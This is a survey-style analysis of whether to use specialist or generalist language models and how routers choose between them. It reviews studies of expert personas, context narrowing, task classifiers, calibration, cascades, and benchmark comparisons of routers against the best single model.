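The easiest way to make a specialist is to give the same model a different prompt. Many systems use personas, which are instructions to act as, for example, an expert mathematician. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested whether this works. They ran six small open models with 12 personas, each in short, medium and long versions. Eight personas were experts matched to subjects such as coding and writing, and four described a manner, such as a critic's or a safety monitor's.

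Personas helped the models with some tasks and hurt them on others. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores written replies from 1 to 10, the long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering. The researchers attribute such gains to better structure, format and tone. A safety-monitor persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. However, MT-Bench scores fell by 0.65 points for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, a model correctly calculated that two dice have a 35/36 probability of totalling at least 3, but got the same problem wrong when given a mathematician persona.

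On MMLU's multiple-choice knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. Results for individual models varied widely. The last column below averages all 12 personas, whether or not they suited the question.

| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
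| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The matched expert persona did better than the average persona in two models, worse in two and the same in one. No model did better with a persona than without one. A router that picked the right expert persona for every question would therefore have scored below the same model without a persona on this test.

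Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a model prioritise following instructions over recalling facts. That may not explain the largest drops in score. With a matched expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on social science questions, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Failing to recall some facts should not push a score below chance, so some answers may have been in a format the scorer could not parse.

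The researchers then built PRISM, which trains the useful persona behaviour into an adapter and adds a gate that routes each question to either the plain model or the adapted one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate used the adapter for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three-quarters of the safety tests. Knowledge accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. With the two R1 models, which had been trained to reason at length, the gate sent over 97% of questions to the plain model. The team tested PRISM only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current large models may well react less to personas.

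A persona gives the model a role but no new information. Instructions can also contain worked examples, a procedure or the required answer format, which have worked better. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, an earlier method, Medprompt, enabled a general model to match or beat medically tuned ones on standard tests. It showed the model examples chosen to suit each question, had it write out its reasoning, and combined its answers from several runs with the options in different orders. Such a prompt can turn a general model into a real specialist, but it also reduces the need for a separately trained one.

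### Narrow context

Even with the same model, a specialist may do better because it has fewer wrong tools to call and less irrelevant text to process. For example, the tutoring service's coding specialist doesn't need a circuit simulator or instructions for marking algebra, so both can be left out.

In HAMMR, the image-question system described earlier, faulty tool calls were far more common in the agent that had every tool than in the specialists. Yu and colleagues' explanation for the chemistry errors is consistent with this, as is the finding that longer personas lower accuracy more. Length itself also seems to hurt performance. In He and colleagues' finance test, F1 fell from 40.2 to 16.7 as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,200 words. Most of this evidence is indirect, however. HAMMR's model was old, and a long financial report is harder partly because the two halves of a contradiction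 may be many pages apart. If the report were split into sections for separate agents, none of them might see both halves.

A study of deliberately wrong answers shows how a narrow view can fail. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, wanted a model to produce realistic student mistakes for use in tutoring and teacher training. Each mistake had to belong to one of five classes:

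- a careless slip;
- a gap in knowledge;
- a misconception;
- the wrong choice of method;
- a failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together.

Yang and Li first tried five specialist agents, one for each class of mistake. The specialists often produced mistakes of a neighbouring class, especially by confusing misconceptions with wrong choices of method. Yang and Li attribute this to each agent lacking the context to tell its own class from the others. A student who uses the wrong formula may have misunderstood a concept or misjudged what kind of problem it is, and an agent given only the definition of "misconception" has little basis for excluding the second case. They therefore used a single agent that was given all five definitions.

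This preliminary experiment guided their design, but they did not measure how much the wider view helped. It certainly did not eliminate the errors. In a pilot, GPT-5 saw all the definitions and the correct answer but still missed the requested class in 18 of 100 drafts. When the requested class was failure to see how the parts fit together, it missed in 10 of 20.

Narrowing an agent's context seems safe when the omitted material is irrelevant to the task, as a circuit simulator is to a coding question. It is riskier when the agent needs to know what lies just outside its task to do it well. Giving each specialist a one-line description of neighbouring specialists, without their full instructions and tools, may keep most of the benefit of a narrow context. Merging several specialists into one agent also restores the wider context, but it makes the prompt longer again.

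### Which advantages last

An operator can replace the generalist whenever a better one appears, but a specialist's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, so g rises in the break-even formula while s does not. Retraining the specialist from a newer base raises s again, but often by less than before. Doll and colleagues' pre-training added 6.6 points to a model that started at 49.7%, 5.8 to one at 59.1%, and 1.6 to the largest, at 71.9%. The last gain is about as large as the standard error of each score. The largest model had presumably already learned much of what the medical documents contained, and it had fewer mistakes left to correct. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which describes a family of finance models, also suggests that adaptation may become harder as base models get stronger.

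Other medical studies find little advantage in tuned models, but they often compare small or old specialists with large, new generalists. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* found no notable gain from medical tuning on Italian medical exams and suggests that such tuning may no longer be necessary for multiple-choice questions. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but cautions that the models also differed in generation and scale, so its results do not show that tuning is ineffective. For an operator choosing between existing models, how much their performance differs matters more than why.

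HuatuoGPT-3 shows that tuning a recent model can still produce a large gain when the task needs a kind of answer that general training has not emphasised. But developers of general models can also train for that kind of answer. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5 Chat scored 31.8, GPT-5.2 scored 52.8 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5, although GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below GPT-5.2 on the original HealthBench.

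Advantages that come from something outside the model should last longer. An exact solver, such as a satisfiability solver, gives a correct answer whenever it finishes. A better language model can match that accuracy but can't exceed it. The agent may still make mistakes when it translates a question into the solver's input. Tools that only predict probably give a less lasting advantage. The reaction predictors in ChemToolAgent, for example, are neural networks that are often wrong, so a future general-purpose model could overtake them.

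Access to private data and proprietary tools is another lasting difference. General training can't teach a model what is in a hospital's patient records or let it run a company's internal simulator. Wind and colleagues trained SteuerLLM partly on restricted tax-law material, which general developers may not have. An operator may remove this advantage by giving a generalist the same records and tools. A separate specialist is then worth having only if its narrower context or its training still helps.

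Sometimes the operator cannot give the generalist that access. Doll and colleagues used small models because, they say, German data protection rules make it impractical to send patient data to large models run by outside companies. A hospital in that position has to compare its tuned model with the generalists it can run itself. Among models with 7 billion parameters, Doll and colleagues' best tuned model scores 65.3% on the German exams and the best untuned one 59.1%, so tuning helps a hospital whose hardware can handle nothing larger. But the untuned 24-billion-parameter generalist scores 71.9%, so a hospital that can run it gains no advantage on average from the small specialist.

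## How task classifiers are built and what they do when unsure

To build a task classifier, developers choose what it should predict, collect past questions labelled with the right prediction, and pick a method that uses those examples to predict labels for new questions.

### Topic, difficulty or correctness

Researchers who train classifiers on benchmarks often get topic labels without extra work, because they can label every question from a mathematics benchmark "mathematics". With questions from real users, a person or a language model has to read each one to label it. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, had three language models label search queries with the kind of search agent each one needed. A majority vote settled 80% of the queries, and the model that did best in a manual check of 100 queries decided the rest.

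A question's topic is not always a good guide to which agent can answer it. A query on the border between genomics and general biomedicine, for example, matches a genomics agent's topic, but that agent may return poor results. Kondapalli and colleagues therefore trained their router in two stages. It first learned from the labels. It then chose agents for training queries, the agents ran their searches, and the router earned more reward when an AI judge rated the results as relevant. On queries whose obvious specialist was a poor choice, its results scored 0.918 on NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system ranks its top ten results. Amazon Nova Lite, a general model prompted to choose by topic, scored 0.539. Over all queries the gap was smaller, at 0.771 to 0.594.

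*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's difficulty by the share of models that answer it well. A difficulty label is enough when the models range from weak to strong, since the router only has to decide how strong a model the question needs. But the label can't help a router choose between specialists. In a pool of three models, if only the algebra specialist solves one question and only the coding specialist solves another, both questions get the same label because one model in three solved each.

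Correctness labels, which record whether each model answered each question correctly, contain the most information and take the most work to produce. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, used more than 106,000 graded answers from 11 leading models on 9,662 questions. An operator who adds a model has to run it on the same questions before a router built on these labels can evaluate it. The labels also partly reflect chance, because each model usually answers each question only once. Torti and colleagues point out that when the best model fails and another succeeds, the result may depend on the particular responses sampled.

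### The predictor and the selector

If r(x, m) is the predictor's estimate of model m's chance of answering question x correctly, and c(x, m) is its estimate of the cost, the selector that Torti and colleagues use picks the model with the highest value of

r(x, m) − λ × c(x, m).

Here λ is the accuracy the operator would give up to save one dollar. Suppose the generalist has a 75% chance of solving a question and costs 1 cent, while the algebra specialist has a 72% chance and costs 0.2 cents. At λ = 0 the router picks the generalist. At λ = 5 the generalist scores 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 and the specialist 0.72 − 0.01 = 0.71, so the router picks the specialist.

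The meaning of λ varies between papers. Varshney and colleagues multiply the chance of success by λ and the cost by 1 − λ, so only accuracy counts when λ = 1, whereas in *The Routing Plateau*, described earlier, only accuracy counts when λ = 0. The cost is an estimate too, because an answer's length isn't known until a model writes it. Varshney and colleagues estimate it from each model's median answer length in the training data.

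A topic classifier fits the same form if its estimate for each model is that model's average accuracy on the predicted topic. When only accuracy counts, the choice depends only on the order of the estimates, so a predictor that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would make the same choices. The actual values matter when the router weighs accuracy against cost, or uses a specialist only if its confidence is above a threshold.

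### Six ways to make the prediction

The simplest predictor is a list of written rules, such as sending every question that contains the word "resistor" to the generalist. Rules need no training data, and an operator can see why the router made each choice. In their review of methods for choosing agents, Guo and colleagues describe rules as simple and efficient but poor at handling unforeseen inputs. For example, a rule that treats "current" as a sign of a circuit question would also match a student's question about the current value of a variable in a loop.

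A nearest-neighbour router checks which models correctly answered similar past questions. To find those questions, it turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the past questions whose embeddings are closest to the new one's. As an example with invented figures, suppose the router looks up five neighbours for the earlier question about a resistor in a circuit with two batteries.

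| Past question | Similarity | Generalist | Algebra specialist | Coding specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries and three resistors | 0.92 | right | right | wrong |
| Voltage across one resistor | 0.88 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Current through a bulb | 0.85 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Two equations for two unknown currents | 0.80 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Python function for total resistance | 0.75 | wrong | wrong | right |

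The estimates are 60% for the generalist, 40% for the algebra specialist and 20% for the coding specialist, so the router picks the generalist. Weighting each neighbour by its similarity changes the estimates only slightly. The generalist's estimate becomes (0.92 + 0.88 + 0.85) / 4.20, or 63%, and the estimates for the algebra and coding specialists become 41% and 18%.

With five neighbours, a single lucky answer moves an estimate by 20 points. With 100, an estimate of 60% still has a standard error of about 5 points, so the router can't reliably distinguish models that differ by two or three points. Using more neighbours gives steadier estimates but brings in questions less like the new one.

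*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) found that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router matched and often beat more complex ones, and Lu and colleagues found that different families of router score much alike. Torti and colleagues offer an explanation based on two routing benchmarks, where 95.5% and 97.3% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from the same dataset as the question. The router was therefore mostly identifying the dataset and picking the model that does best on it, much as a task-type table would.

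Nearest-neighbour routing stops working on unfamiliar tasks. When Torti and colleagues removed a question's own dataset from the training data, about 80% of the question's neighbours came from a single other dataset, which was rarely the best guide to which model to use. The router then did no better than the best single model on a combined score for accuracy and cost. Both scored 0.662 on one benchmark, and the router scored 0.753 against the single model's 0.758 on the other.

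A clustering router groups past questions by their embeddings and finds the best model for each group in advance. It then sends each new question to the model for the nearest group, as if looking up a task type in a table, except that a program has defined the types. Estimates of model performance are steady for a large group, but every question in the group gets the same model, and Guo and colleagues criticise this matching as too coarse. In a softer version by Torti and colleagues, a classifier estimates the probability that a question belongs to each known dataset, and the router averages each model's past results, weighted by those probabilities. On unfamiliar datasets, this raised the combined score from 0.662 to 0.701 on one benchmark and from 0.753 to 0.760 on the other.

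A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model, such as RoBERTa, that developers train to output a score for each category or each model instead of text. It can learn which features of a question matter for routing, whereas an embedding reflects general similarity. Developers have to retrain it whenever the categories change.

Pairwise preference models learn from comparisons. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of answers to the same question, with five possible verdicts from "much better" through "equal" to "much worse". From these verdicts their router learns to give each model a score β that depends on the question. The chance that model a beats model b is

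e^βₐ / (e^βₐ + θ × e^β_b),

where θ is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. With scores of 1.0 and 0.5 and θ = 1.5, model a wins 52% of the time, model b 29%, and they tie 19% of the time. Preference labels work for tasks such as essays, where no answer key exists. But they are relative, so the better of two wrong answers still counts as a win.

Some preference models give each model one overall rating, like a chess player's Elo rating, and ignore the question. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a router with others on seven test sets. It averaged 44.7 points, against 45.5 for the best router and 38.7 for always using the largest model. Most of the best router's gain over the largest model therefore didn't depend on reading the question.

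Finally, an operator can describe the available models or agents in a prompt and ask a language model to choose. Adding an agent requires only a new description. When there are many agents, a search usually narrows them to a shortlist first. Guo and colleagues group agents by function and prevent the language model from writing the name of any agent outside the chosen group. This rules out invented names, but if the group is wrong, the model cannot choose the right agent.

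### How classifiers cope with unfamiliar wording

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) compares several classifiers that label questions by topic. Most of them use activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a text. One approach trains a small neural network to predict a label from a question's average activations. Another, VecStat, needs no such training. It averages the activations for examples of each category and gives a new question the label of the category it most resembles. The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa and prompted language models to choose a label. The table shows the share of questions each method labelled correctly. The first three methods use Qwen3-32B.

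| Test | Trained network | VecStat | Prompted model | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.9% | 100% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 86.9% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 42.3% |
| Programming languages | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Seven branches of mathematics (average) | 78.7% | 56.7% | 60.9% | 77.2% |

All four methods easily tell programming languages apart, but branches of mathematics are harder to distinguish, and the trained classifiers are clearly better at it. Confusing one branch with another would sometimes do little harm in a router. For example, VecStat recognised only 3% of prealgebra questions, but if it labelled the rest "algebra", an algebra specialist could probably handle them.

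RoBERTa's 42.3% is more worrying. All its mathematics training examples came from GSM8K, a set of short word problems. It labelled every new GSM8K question correctly but mislabelled most competition problems, probably because they are written in a different style. An operator who tested it only on questions like its training data would have missed this weakness.

The researchers then had GPT-4o disguise MATH500 problems as coding tasks. With the lightest disguise, the trained network recognised 11.7% of the problems as mathematics and VecStat recognised 64.9%. NormStat, a simpler training-free method that records only the overall size of the activations, recognised 92.3%. With the heaviest disguise, which presented each problem as a bug report, all of these methods scored zero, while a prompted GPT-5 scored 64%.

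The evidence is mixed for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that training-free methods are more robust. A network trained on the last token's activations alone scored 61.6% on the lightest disguise, close to VecStat. NormStat recognised only 24.6% of the problems in HumanEval, an ordinary coding test, as code, so part of its success with disguised mathematics may come from a bias against that label.

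The training-free methods had their clearest advantage on prompts that mixed mathematics and code. No single label is correct for such a prompt, so a router needs a classifier that estimates the share of each subject. VecStat's estimate of the mathematics share was typically off by about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for the trained network. Chen and colleagues did not test whether better labels led to better answers.

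### NVIDIA's activation router

Varshney and colleagues use activations to predict directly whether a model will answer correctly. An open language model called the encoder reads the question but doesn't answer it. The router takes the encoder's activations at the last token, where they can reflect the whole question, and compresses them to a few hundred numbers at most. A small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability of success for every model in the pool. The encoder doesn't have to belong to the pool. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B gave the best predictions for all 11 leading models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.

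The researchers tested the router on three pools, training it on 85% of the questions and testing it on the rest.

| Pool | Best single model | Nearest neighbours | NVIDIA's router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 leading models | 65.4% | 71.2% | 76.3% | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 80.3% | 83.4% | 89.4% |

The router beat the best single model by 10.9, 4.2 and 1.2 points. It isn't clear how much of the 10.9-point gain came from recognising which benchmark a question belonged to, because the comparison includes no task-type table. The smallest gain, 1.2 points, was in the mixed pool, which contains the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine models in that pool were correct on the same 52.5% of questions, which left less for a router to improve.

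These figures match the paper's separate table of routed accuracy to within about 0.2 points, but those for one rival method, matrix factorisation, do not. For the small pool, one table implies that matrix factorisation beat the best single model by 2 points, while the other puts it 4.4 points behind. The paper also states that NVIDIA's router lost the least accuracy of any when trained on science and technology questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences. But the paper's results show a loss of 0.74 points for that router, 0.43 for the nearest-neighbour router and 0.40 for another rival.

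The router's accuracy fell more when the questions differed more from its training data. When the researchers removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from the training data, accuracy on those questions fell by 11.4 points.

Torti and colleagues tested the same idea with a smaller encoder, on datasets that were not in the training data. Replacing embeddings with activations raised the nearest-neighbour router's combined score from 0.662 to 0.701 on one benchmark and from 0.753 to 0.773 on the other. NVIDIA's network scored 0.695 and 0.783 with the same encoder, so most of the benefit seems to come from the activations rather than the network. One reason may be that activations are better at matching questions by answer format. On the first benchmark, using activations raised the share of neighbours with the same format as the new question (multiple-choice or free-form)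 from 76.4% to 99.9%.

Most of these gains appeared only when the score included cost. When it measured accuracy alone, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on unfamiliar datasets. The model pools in their benchmarks are old, but the result suggests that NVIDIA's accuracy gains depend on training questions that resemble the test questions.

### Confidence and fallback

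When a router has low confidence in its choice of specialist, it can fall back to the generalist. This requires a useful confidence estimate. The estimate is calibrated if the router is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels.

The router should fall back to the generalist whenever its confidence is below the break-even accuracy, which is 80% in the earlier example (right specialist 80%, wrong specialist 50%, generalist 74%). Suppose the router's confidence is 95% on 70% of questions and 60% on the rest, and both figures match its actual accuracy. Without a fallback, the system scores 75.4%. Sending the uncertain questions to the generalist raises this to 77.2%. If the router's confidence on those questions were 85% while its accuracy was still 60%, it would never fall back and the gain would disappear. The gain would also shrink if the generalist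 scored below 74% on the uncertain questions.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, reports that one multilingual router was overconfident, with an average confidence of 84.7% but an accuracy of 77.3%. A weaker router was better calibrated, with an average confidence of 59.5% and an accuracy of 61.2%. When the multilingual router withheld the fifth of its decisions it was least confident in, its accuracy on the rest rose to 83.3%, which implies that about 53% of the withheld decisions were correct. A fallback therefore discards many correct decisions along with the wrong ones.

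A confidence threshold also misses errors that the router makes with high confidence. The multilingual router made 73 errors, 17 of them with at least 90% confidence, so a 90% threshold would have missed them. The weaker router made 125 errors, all with confidence below 90%.

Operators can recalibrate a router by testing it on a separate set of labelled questions. *UCCI* (2026) uses isotonic regression, which replaces each raw confidence score with the error rate observed at about that score and never assigns a higher error rate to a higher score. Afterwards, predicted and actual error rates differed by about 3 percentage points on average. The method doesn't change the order of the scores, so a wrong decision that ranked above most right ones still does. It also can't correct overconfidence on a kind of question that is missing from the calibration set. RoBERTa's result on competition mathematics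 shows how large such an unnoticed error can be.

### Cascades

A cascade keeps the first model's answer if it looks reliable and otherwise sends the task to a stronger model. This is more accurate than sending every task to the stronger model only if, among the answers the cascade keeps, the first model is right more often than the stronger model would have been.

Cascades that route by confidence are often about as accurate as the stronger model alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a cascade in which Qwen3-8B either kept its own answer or passed the question to Qwen3.7-Flash, depending on its confidence. With the paper's best training method, the cascade scored between 82.4% and 82.8% and cost less than sending every question to the stronger model, which scored 82.6%. Moslem and Kelleher describe a similar result from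 another benchmark, in which small models matched large ones on the 20% of queries where the small models were most confident.

The stopping rule is hard to get right. *RouteNLP* (2026) measures uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes, and uses 500 test examples to set the threshold so that about 95% of acceptable answers pass. The paper claims this guarantees that no more than 5% of all answers will be poor ones that pass, but it doesn't, because a model that is equally confident when right and wrong would also pass about 95% of its poor answers. The measured rate of poor answers passing was 4.2%, within the target, but the paper acknowledges that its guarantee fails if new questions differ from the test examples.

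When a cascade passes a question on, a second model has to process it and the answer takes longer. Varshney and colleagues argue that cascades get their robustness from this extra work and don't improve any single routing decision.

### Routers that consult several models

A router can also query several models in turn and combine their answers. The router in *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) is itself a small language model, with 3 billion parameters. It reasons about the question, writes a sub-question for a model it chooses, reads the reply, and then either queries another model or gives a final answer. It can make up to four calls. To find the birthplace of a film's director, it could query one model for the director's name and another for that person's birthplace.

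Zhang and colleagues trained Router-R1 by reinforcement learning on 14,000 factual questions. They penalised output in the wrong format and rewarded final answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The reward can also include cost, but it didn't in the main experiment. On seven sets of factual questions, Router-R1 averaged 41.6% exact matches, compared with 33.8% for a baseline that always consulted the largest model.

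That baseline doesn't show what the largest model would have scored alone, because the same 3-billion-parameter model received its reply and wrote the final answer. Part of the gap may also come from wording, because Router-R1's training rewarded exact matches. On four of the datasets, its lead over a version that only prompted the small model to choose was 8.6 points on exact matches, but 5.1 on a score that gives credit for partly matching answers.

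Feng and colleagues, who include all three of Router-R1's authors, later tested Router-R1 on a wider range of tasks and compared it with the largest model answering directly. Router-R1 averaged 22.3 points and the largest model 38.7. On general tasks, including mathematics and coding, the scores were 35.6 and 70.3. Two other routers that consulted models over several rounds did about as badly. Feng and colleagues suggest that extra rounds add redundant information, and that the results depend on the small model that splits up the question and assembles the answer. The tasks also differ from the factual questions in Router-R1's original training. Still, the result suggests that consulting strong models may not help if a weak one writes the final answer.

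### Choosing between a model and an agent

Some routers choose between a plain language model and a full agent. In *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how to do this without labels. They ran GPT-4o and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 on 87 questions and stored both systems' answers and response times, but not the correct answers. For a new question, their router looks up similar stored cases and has a language model compare them using fixed criteria. For example, if both systems gave the same answer to similar questions, the plain model might be enough.

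The stored questions came from MMLU and from GAIA, whose tasks are harder and often require searching. One test set reused the stored questions, another contained paraphrases of them, and the third contained new questions, so the third is the fairest test.

| New questions | Plain model | Router | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.0% | 87.7% | 98.2% |
| GAIA | 23% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| All | 64% | 77% | 87% |
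| Average time | 4.5 seconds | 92 seconds | 232 seconds |

The router saved more than half of the agent's time but was 10 points less accurate than using the agent for everything. On MMLU, the agent scored 12 points higher than the plain model, but the router scored less than 2 points higher.

The stored experience also helped less on new questions than on familiar ones. Wang and colleagues scored how well each router chose, from 0 to 1, and compared their method with a router that saw only written descriptions of the two systems. With GPT-5 as the router, stored experience and the fixed criteria raised the score on new questions from 0.26 to 0.61. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method scored lower than the written descriptions alone (0.54 against 0.58), and with Claude Sonnet 4 the two scored the same (0.56). These results contradict the paper's statement that the full method did best on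 new questions with all three models tested.

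## Large comparisons of routers with the best single model

Routers can beat the best model in their pool, but in large comparisons the gains have been small. The clearest evidence is LLMRouterBench, in which Li and colleagues found gains of up to 3.9 points among small models and 2.6 points among leading models of 2025. Companies that test the routers they sell mostly report accuracy no higher than the strongest model's, at a much lower price.

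LLMRouterBench covers 21 datasets, 33 models and ten routing methods, with about 390,000 graded answers. Li and colleagues trained each research router on 70% of the questions and tested it on the other 30%, using five random splits. Their averages give every dataset equal weight. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, which favours the routers. On unfamiliar datasets, Torti and colleagues found no router that beat the best single model on accuracy alone.

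### Twenty small models

The first setting has 20 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 and 2025. The 15 datasets cover mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and recognising emotions in dialogue.

| System | Average accuracy | Compared with best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (best single model) | 68.0% | – |
| Avengers | 71.9% | +3.9 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% | +3.9 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% | +3.2 |
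| GraphRouter | 70.3% | +2.3 |
| RouterDC | 61.3% | −6.7 |
| Random choice | 48.8% | −19.2 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | +5.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6% | +23.6 |

Four of the five routers beat Qwen3-8B, but none matched a task-type table that used the best model for each dataset. Avengers, one of the two best routers, is also among the simplest. It is a clustering router with 64 clusters and no neural network to train. RouterDC, which trains a text encoder with 7 billion parameters, beat choosing models at random by 12.5 points but was worse than using Qwen3-8B for everything.

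A model's name was a poor guide to its strengths. Fin-R1, a finance model, tied for first place on the coding test HumanEval but answered only 68.7% of the financial questions correctly, compared with 74.5% for Qwen3-8B. A medical version of Llama 3.1 scored 68.5% on medical exam questions, barely more than the untuned Llama (68.3%) and 13 points below a general reasoning model from DeepSeek. An operator who matched tasks to models by name would have passed over a better model in both fields.

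More than half of Avengers' gain came from two sets of short programming exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. It scored 76% on MBPP and 75% on HumanEval, while Qwen3-8B scored about 55% and 62%. Spread over 15 datasets, these differences add about 2.3 points to the average. Many of the failures on MBPP may have come from the format of the answers rather than a lack of programming ability, because both Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model did better on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are generally harder. Qwen3-8B solved 68% of those problems, and the DeepSeek model solved 65% of them but only 35% of MBPP. Clearer instructions might fix such failures without a router.

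Li and colleagues also conclude that the choice of embedding model has little effect on routing. The differences they found are small compared with the 20-point gap between the best router and the oracle, but they are not small compared with the gains from routing. With a much smaller embedding model, GraphRouter's score fell from 70.3% to 68.05%, which is no better than Qwen3-8B alone. Avengers and EmbedLLM lost at most 1.5 points with either of the two weaker embedding models.

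The oracle's score rose quickly as the pool grew from very small to moderate, then levelled off. Choosing the models with the highest average accuracy gave the oracle a better score than choosing the same number at random. An operator may therefore do better to pick a few strong models than to maintain a large pool.

### Why similar models favour routing

A router that chooses models by task type can beat the best single model only if another model does better on some type of task. Suppose one model scores 70% on algebra and 50% on coding, while a second scores 50% on algebra and 70% on coding. Either model alone averages 60%, and a router that sends each subject to the better model averages 70%. If the first model then improves by 20 points on both subjects, it averages 80% alone, and so does the router, because the second model no longer beats it on either subject. The first model is still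 relatively better at algebra and the second at coding, but routing by subject no longer helps.

One model is less likely to dominate like this when the pool is restricted to models of similar size. Over all the questions, Qwen3-8B led or tied on only 4 of the 15 datasets, while GPT-5 led or tied on 7 of 10 in the flagship pool described below. The perfect table could therefore add 5.1 points in the first pool and 3.2 in the flagship pool.

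The small models were similar in size, but their average accuracy ranged from about 24% to 68%. The benefit came from having several good models with different strengths, and it applies only to operators who have to use small models. A gain of 3.9 points over an 8-billion-parameter model does not show whether the routed system would beat a much larger generalist.

### Thirteen flagship models

The second setting tests 13 commercial and open models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on questions from ten harder datasets. The routers here can trade accuracy for lower cost, so the table shows the most accurate configuration reported for each.

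| System | Average accuracy | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (best single model) | 66.0% | – |
| Avengers-Pro | 68.6% | +2.6 |
| GraphRouter | 67.8% | +1.8 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | +1.7 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | −6.3 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | −8.4 |
| OpenRouter (nine datasets) | 49.7% | −15.9 |
| Random choice | 53.5% | −12.5 |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.2% | +3.2 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | +19.7 |

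Li and colleagues describe the best result, from Avengers-Pro, as a gain of up to 4% over GPT-5, which is a relative figure equal to 2.6 points. With a different setting, Avengers-Pro could match GPT-5's accuracy while spending up to 31.7% less.

All of Avengers-Pro's gain over GPT-5 came from the three datasets on which GPT-5 was not the best model. It scored 18.5 points higher than GPT-5 on SWE-Bench (fixing faults in real software), 9.1 higher on SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 6.0 higher on ArenaHard (open-ended requests). It did slightly worse than GPT-5 on each of the other seven datasets.

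SWE-Bench accounts for about 70% of Avengers-Pro's gain over GPT-5. Without it, the lead is 0.9 points. GPT-5 solved 17% of the SWE-Bench tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35%, so the router gained a lot by avoiding GPT-5 on them. Scores this low suggest that the models worked without the tools a coding agent normally has. If so, the gap between them may not carry over to practical use.

The gains for GraphRouter and RouteLLM are less certain. At its cheapest setting, GraphRouter had almost exactly the same accuracy and cost as Qwen3-235B on nearly every dataset, so it must have sent almost every question to that model. Yet on ArenaHard it scored 85.1% at the same cost, while Qwen3-235B scored 74.2%. RouteLLM scored 81.2% there, although it could choose only between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 (69.9%). One possible explanation is that ArenaHard's AI judge graded these two routers' answers in a different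 round from the single models' answers. Without ArenaHard, RouteLLM's lead over GPT-5 falls from 1.7 to 0.7 points and GraphRouter's from 1.8 to 0.2, while Avengers-Pro's falls only to 2.3.

FrugalGPT and HybridLLM also chose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, and both scored well below GPT-5. They saved money by often using Qwen3-235B, but it was wrong too often for them to match GPT-5.

### OpenRouter's commercial router

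OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models and offers a router that chooses among them. Li and colleagues report that the router did 24.7% worse than GPT-5, again in relative terms. They left out one dataset, a test of tool use, because the router does not support tools. On the other nine, GPT-5 scored 65.6% and OpenRouter 49.7%, a difference of 15.9 points. Choosing models at random from Li and colleagues' own pool would have scored 55.0%.

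OpenRouter's router chose from its own pool, which contained 28 models on 1 December 2025. The pool included the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and much weaker ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenRouter scored 43% and GPT-5 scored 88%.

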